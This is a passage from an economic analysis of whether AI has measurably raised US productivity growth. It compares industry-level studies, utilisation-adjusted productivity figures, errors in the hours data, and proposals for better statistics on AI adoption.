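*AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*, by Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, finds a different result from Luck's with similar data. It covers 59 industries from 2021 to 2024 and measures exposure as the share of an industry's tasks that people could finish in less than half the time with a language model and related software. Output per hour grew much faster in more exposed industries. Total factor productivity also grew faster in those industries, but not by enough to rule out chance.

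The two results can differ because total factor productivity leaves out gains from giving each worker more equipment, and the more exposed industries had been buying a lot of it. An industry where AI could halve the time for 50% of tasks increased its information-processing equipment by about 7 points more than one where the share was 20%. The more exposed industries may have bought the equipment to use AI, but industries with many programmers and analysts would buy a lot of computers anyway.

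Luck asked whether productivity growth had sped up in exposed industries, while Pabilonia and colleagues asked whether it was faster there than in other industries. Software publishing, one of the most exposed industries, had fast productivity growth long before generative AI.

Highfill and Samuels, at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, allowed for earlier growth by comparing how growth changed after 2021 in AI-intensive industries and in other industries. They studied 61 industries and counted one as AI-intensive if it belonged to the quarter of sectors with the highest AI use in 2022. In the AI-intensive group, output per hour grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster than expected, and total factor productivity grew 2.1 points faster. Labour also contributed less to output growth in that group, which they interpreted as a sign that AI saves labour.

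Their own averages give a less exciting picture of the result for output per hour:

| Growth in output per hour, % a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Other industries | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Almost all of the 1.3-point effect comes from a slowdown in industries that use little AI. The method assumes that economic shocks affect these industries and AI-intensive ones equally, but the pandemic did not affect them equally. Hotels and restaurants are in the group that slowed, and the pandemic's distortions of productivity were unwinding in 2022. Total factor productivity growth in the AI-intensive group did rise, from 0.7% to 2.0%.

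The timing is also a problem, because in 2022 only 5.2% of companies had used or even tested AI. Even if one firm in ten had done so in the AI-intensive sectors, those firms would have needed extra productivity gains of about 20% a year to raise their sectors' total factor productivity growth by two percentage points. When Highfill and Samuels sorted sectors by AI use in 2018 instead, the labour saving remained, but the productivity effects shrank by more than half and were no longer statistically significant.

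| Study | Years | Measure of AI | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Innovation Group (Syverson) | 2019–25 against 2007–19 | Firms using AI | Change in contribution | Positive, could be chance |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Late 2023 to mid-2025 | Firms using AI | Growth | Positive |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | The same, against 2010–19 | Firms using AI | Change in contribution | Almost none |
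| CSIS (Luck) | To 2024 | Six exposure measures | Change in growth | None |
| Pabilonia and colleagues | 2021–24 | Exposure of tasks | Growth | Strongly positive |
| Highfill and Samuels | 2022–23 against 1998–2021 | Sectors using most AI | Change in growth | Positive, depends on the year used to rank sectors |

Studies of AI and productivity growth find a clear link, while studies of AI and changes in productivity growth mostly find a weak link or none. We would expect this if AI spread first through industries whose productivity was already growing quickly, and if it had added little to that growth by 2024.

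### Better technology or harder work

Output per hour can also rise because people work harder or machines run for longer, which economists call higher utilisation. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series tries to remove this effect, using a method from a 2006 paper by Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball. Economists can't observe effort directly, so they estimate it mainly from average hours, because busy firms tend to lengthen the working week and ask for more effort at the same time.

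Luck cites this series as support. Total factor productivity adjusted for utilisation grew 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. It fell 0.42% over the four quarters to the second quarter, according to the San Francisco Fed's August update. Over that later period, unadjusted total factor productivity rose 1.1% and output per hour rose about 2.0%. More intensive use of workers and equipment contributed 1.5 points of the rise in output per hour, and capital per hour and changes in the workforce together contributed 0.9. That leaves −0.4 points for technology and everything else.

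Technology presumably did not get worse. The quarterly figures range from growth of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to a fall of 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026, both at annual rates, so any one year is a very noisy measure. A single year also leaves out the earlier years of the pickup. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) estimates that output per hour grew 2.5% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026, and attributes part of that growth to investment and utilisation.

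Because the adjustment relies on average hours, an effect of AI on working time would distort it. If people with AI tools take on more work and record longer hours, the method attributes part of the extra output to effort. If AI lets them go home earlier and they report the shorter hours, the method counts the reduction as slack and overstates technology's contribution.

### The economists who see AI in the figures

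The best-known case that AI's productivity gains had arrived is Brynjolfsson's February 2026 article in the Financial Times. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) sets out his evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, while forecasters' running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 3.7%. Brynjolfsson wrote that high output with fewer workers "is the hallmark of productivity growth" (quoted in The Decoder).

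Half of that evidence soon weakened when the first official estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 1.4%, held down partly by the government shutdown. Full-year productivity growth is now estimated at 2.3%, below Brynjolfsson's 2.7% but well above the average of the previous decade.

The revision to jobs may itself be flawed. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to the monthly survey but leave them out of unemployment insurance reports, which require a name and Social Security number. The benchmark revision is based on those insurance reports, so it can remove people who are still working. The 403,000 jobs removed from the 2025 figures are about 0.25% of American employment. If half of them were real, measured growth in hours over the year was about 0.13 points too low and productivity growth was too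 high by the same amount, which is slightly more than the Congressional Budget Office's whole allowance for AI.

If workers did leave, lower immigration could also have raised measured productivity. The Economist argues that tighter policy has removed many people from farming and construction, where output per worker is low, and that a sharp fall in temporary jobs has had a similar effect. If 1% of workers leave and each had produced half the average, output falls 0.5%, hours fall 1%, and productivity rises about 0.5% even though nobody has become more efficient.

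Other optimists point to the technology industries. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He accepts that earlier job cuts corrected for overhiring in the pandemic, but thinks cuts during a boom imply a large contribution from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy.

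This is better evidence than the national totals because it comes from the sector where an effect should appear first. However, that sector also includes firms that sell AI, and Carollo and colleagues say that makers of AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Suppose a sector of three million workers produces $1.5 trillion a year, and a new AI company with 10,000 staff adds $30 billion. Output rises 2% and employment 0.3%, so the sector's productivity rises about 1.7%, even if no other firm has become more efficient. Highfill and Samuels could not separate makers of AI from users either.

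Indeed Hiring Lab, the jobs website's research arm, also sees the steady combination of rising output and flat hours as a possible early sign of AI. Pay data provide little support for that interpretation so far. Real hourly compensation rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.4%. The share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Firms may be keeping the gains, or productivity growth may be overstated.

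### Could AI be the reason hours slowed?

Luck treats slower growth in hours as an alternative explanation to AI, but AI could have caused that slowdown. A firm that can do the same work with fewer people may stop hiring. AI might also lead firms to hoard less labour, in which case his two explanations would overlap.

Surveys of time saved put an upper limit on this. Workers reported savings equal to 2.2% of all hours in early 2026. If employers had cut paid hours by the full amount saved, hours growth would have slowed by about 0.7 points a year since ChatGPT came out. That is about half of Luck's 1.3 points, and the assumption behind it is clearly too strong. The Danish payroll study found little or no fall in recorded hours among chatbot users.

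Employers' accounts suggest an even smaller effect. Goldschlag reports that more than 95% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey said AI had not changed their headcount, and that the rest were evenly split between increases and cuts. He also cites two studies that used the household survey. One found little difference between workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI, while the other found lower employment and shorter hours in the more exposed jobs.

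The most worrying evidence comes from the payroll company ADP's records, in which Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to others. But two other studies found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. Even taken at face value, a 16% fall would have little effect on total hours. If such workers made up 3% of the workforce, it would remove about 0.5% of jobs, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year over three years.

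So AI may explain part of the slowdown in hours, but probably not most of it, at least up to 2025. Luck's industry test is less informative about the period since then, because his detailed data end in 2024. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saved workers 1.6% of their hours in late 2024 (revised from 1.4%), well below the 2.2% for 2026. Few offices at the time had AI agents that could carry out long tasks alone. Luck's test may therefore be right about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 but a poor guide to what firms are doing now.

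### How much errors in industry hours matter

Comparing industries is a weak test of AI's effects even with perfect data, because productivity growth differs so much between industries for other reasons. Suppose that those reasons alone give productivity growth across 60 industries a standard deviation of 3 points a year. The estimated gap in growth between an average industry and one whose exposure to AI is one standard deviation higher then has a standard error of 3/√60, or 0.39 points. The true gap must be 2.8 times the standard error, or 1.1 points a year, for a study to detect it 80% of the time. With only 20 sectors, the gap must be 1.9 points.

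The surveys suggest a much smaller effect. Bick and colleagues' most favourable estimate was that AI could have raised output by 1.2% by late 2024, or 0.6 points a year over two years. If gains are proportional to exposure, and a typical industry's exposure is 50% above or below the average, its annual gain would differ from the average by about 0.3 points. Luck can fairly say that his result rules out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, but it can't rule out an effect of the size the surveys suggest.

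Random errors in industry hours add little to this problem. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point a year, the total standard deviation rises from 3 points to √(9 + 1), or about 3.2, and the smallest detectable gap rises by about 5%.

Errors in recorded hours that are correlated with AI use are much more harmful. If salaried staff in the exposed industries use AI to shorten their hours by 1% over three years, and neither employers nor the household survey record it, measured productivity growth there will be about 0.3 points a year too low, enough to cancel the whole gap the test is looking for. Adding more industries would not correct this. Unrecorded evening work would have the opposite effect and could create a gap where none exists. Both errors are most likely in professional services and software, where many people are salaried and AI use is high.

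Random noise in the measures of AI use also weakens the estimated link, as it can in the surveys of time saved. Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the share rose from 10% to 17%. In a survey covering 2022, a quarter of companies did not know whether they used AI.

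### Data that would connect AI to hours and output

Goldschlag makes eleven proposals, most of which build on existing surveys and records. His appendix reprints the forms that the Census Bureau has used since 2018, in which the definition of AI changes from one survey to the next. He wants the Census Bureau to ask about AI every year, both in its large Annual Business Survey and through the more detailed AI questions in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. This would reduce the noise in measures of AI use and the gaps between years.

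Another of his proposals, adding questions about AI to the Current Population Survey, would help more with hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this household survey to estimate unpaid overtime. With the new questions, economists could see whether people who take up AI report shorter or longer weeks than similar people who don't, which no official American source now shows. However, people may keep reporting the same hours out of habit, even if their hours have changed.

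He also proposes linking firms' answers about AI to state unemployment insurance records. Economists could then compare hiring and job losses at firms that use AI with those at similar firms that don't, instead of relying on an industry's exposure to AI. That would be a much better test of whether AI caused the slowdown in employment. But most states record earnings and not hours, so American researchers would lack data on hours, as do the British statisticians who use tax records.

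Studies of individual firms can already show effects of AI that industry averages hide. Goldschlag cites work on manufacturers by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, which found that labour productivity at firms that adopted AI fell at first and later grew, as the J-curve predicts.

Highfill and Samuels recommend that surveys of AI use collect finer industry detail. They had data on AI for only 19 sectors but on productivity for 61 industries, so they had to treat every industry within a sector as equally AI-intensive. They also want the surveys to ask the same questions every year, get fewer "don't know" answers, and use workable definitions that separate making AI from using it. Such definitions would help researchers interpret the boom in the information sector.

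The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would write some of this into law. Senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young introduced it in June. It would require the Census Bureau to publish quarterly data on AI adoption and its effects on jobs for ten years, and two government departments to report on the subject every year. It would also require a recurring survey of how people divide their time between work and other activities, with questions on the use of new technology in the workplace. If that survey used time diaries, statisticians could check whether the hours people report increasingly differ from the hours they work. However, the bill focuses on the workforce and would not require anyone to connect AI use to output.

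The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Super Intelligence*, a research page named after the federal government's new term for AI, compiles existing data. According to the page, the official productivity accounts capture AI only implicitly, as part of the software that firms invest in. It directs readers to tables that split software into purchased, custom-made and in-house, and to others on computers, energy and services. These tables help track investment and estimate how much of a rise in output per hour comes from new equipment, but they can't separate AI from other software.

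Under any of these proposals, employers would still report the standard working week for salaried staff. To measure the effect of an AI tool that lets an analyst finish work an hour early, statisticians would need linked records of her AI use, her actual hours and her firm's output.
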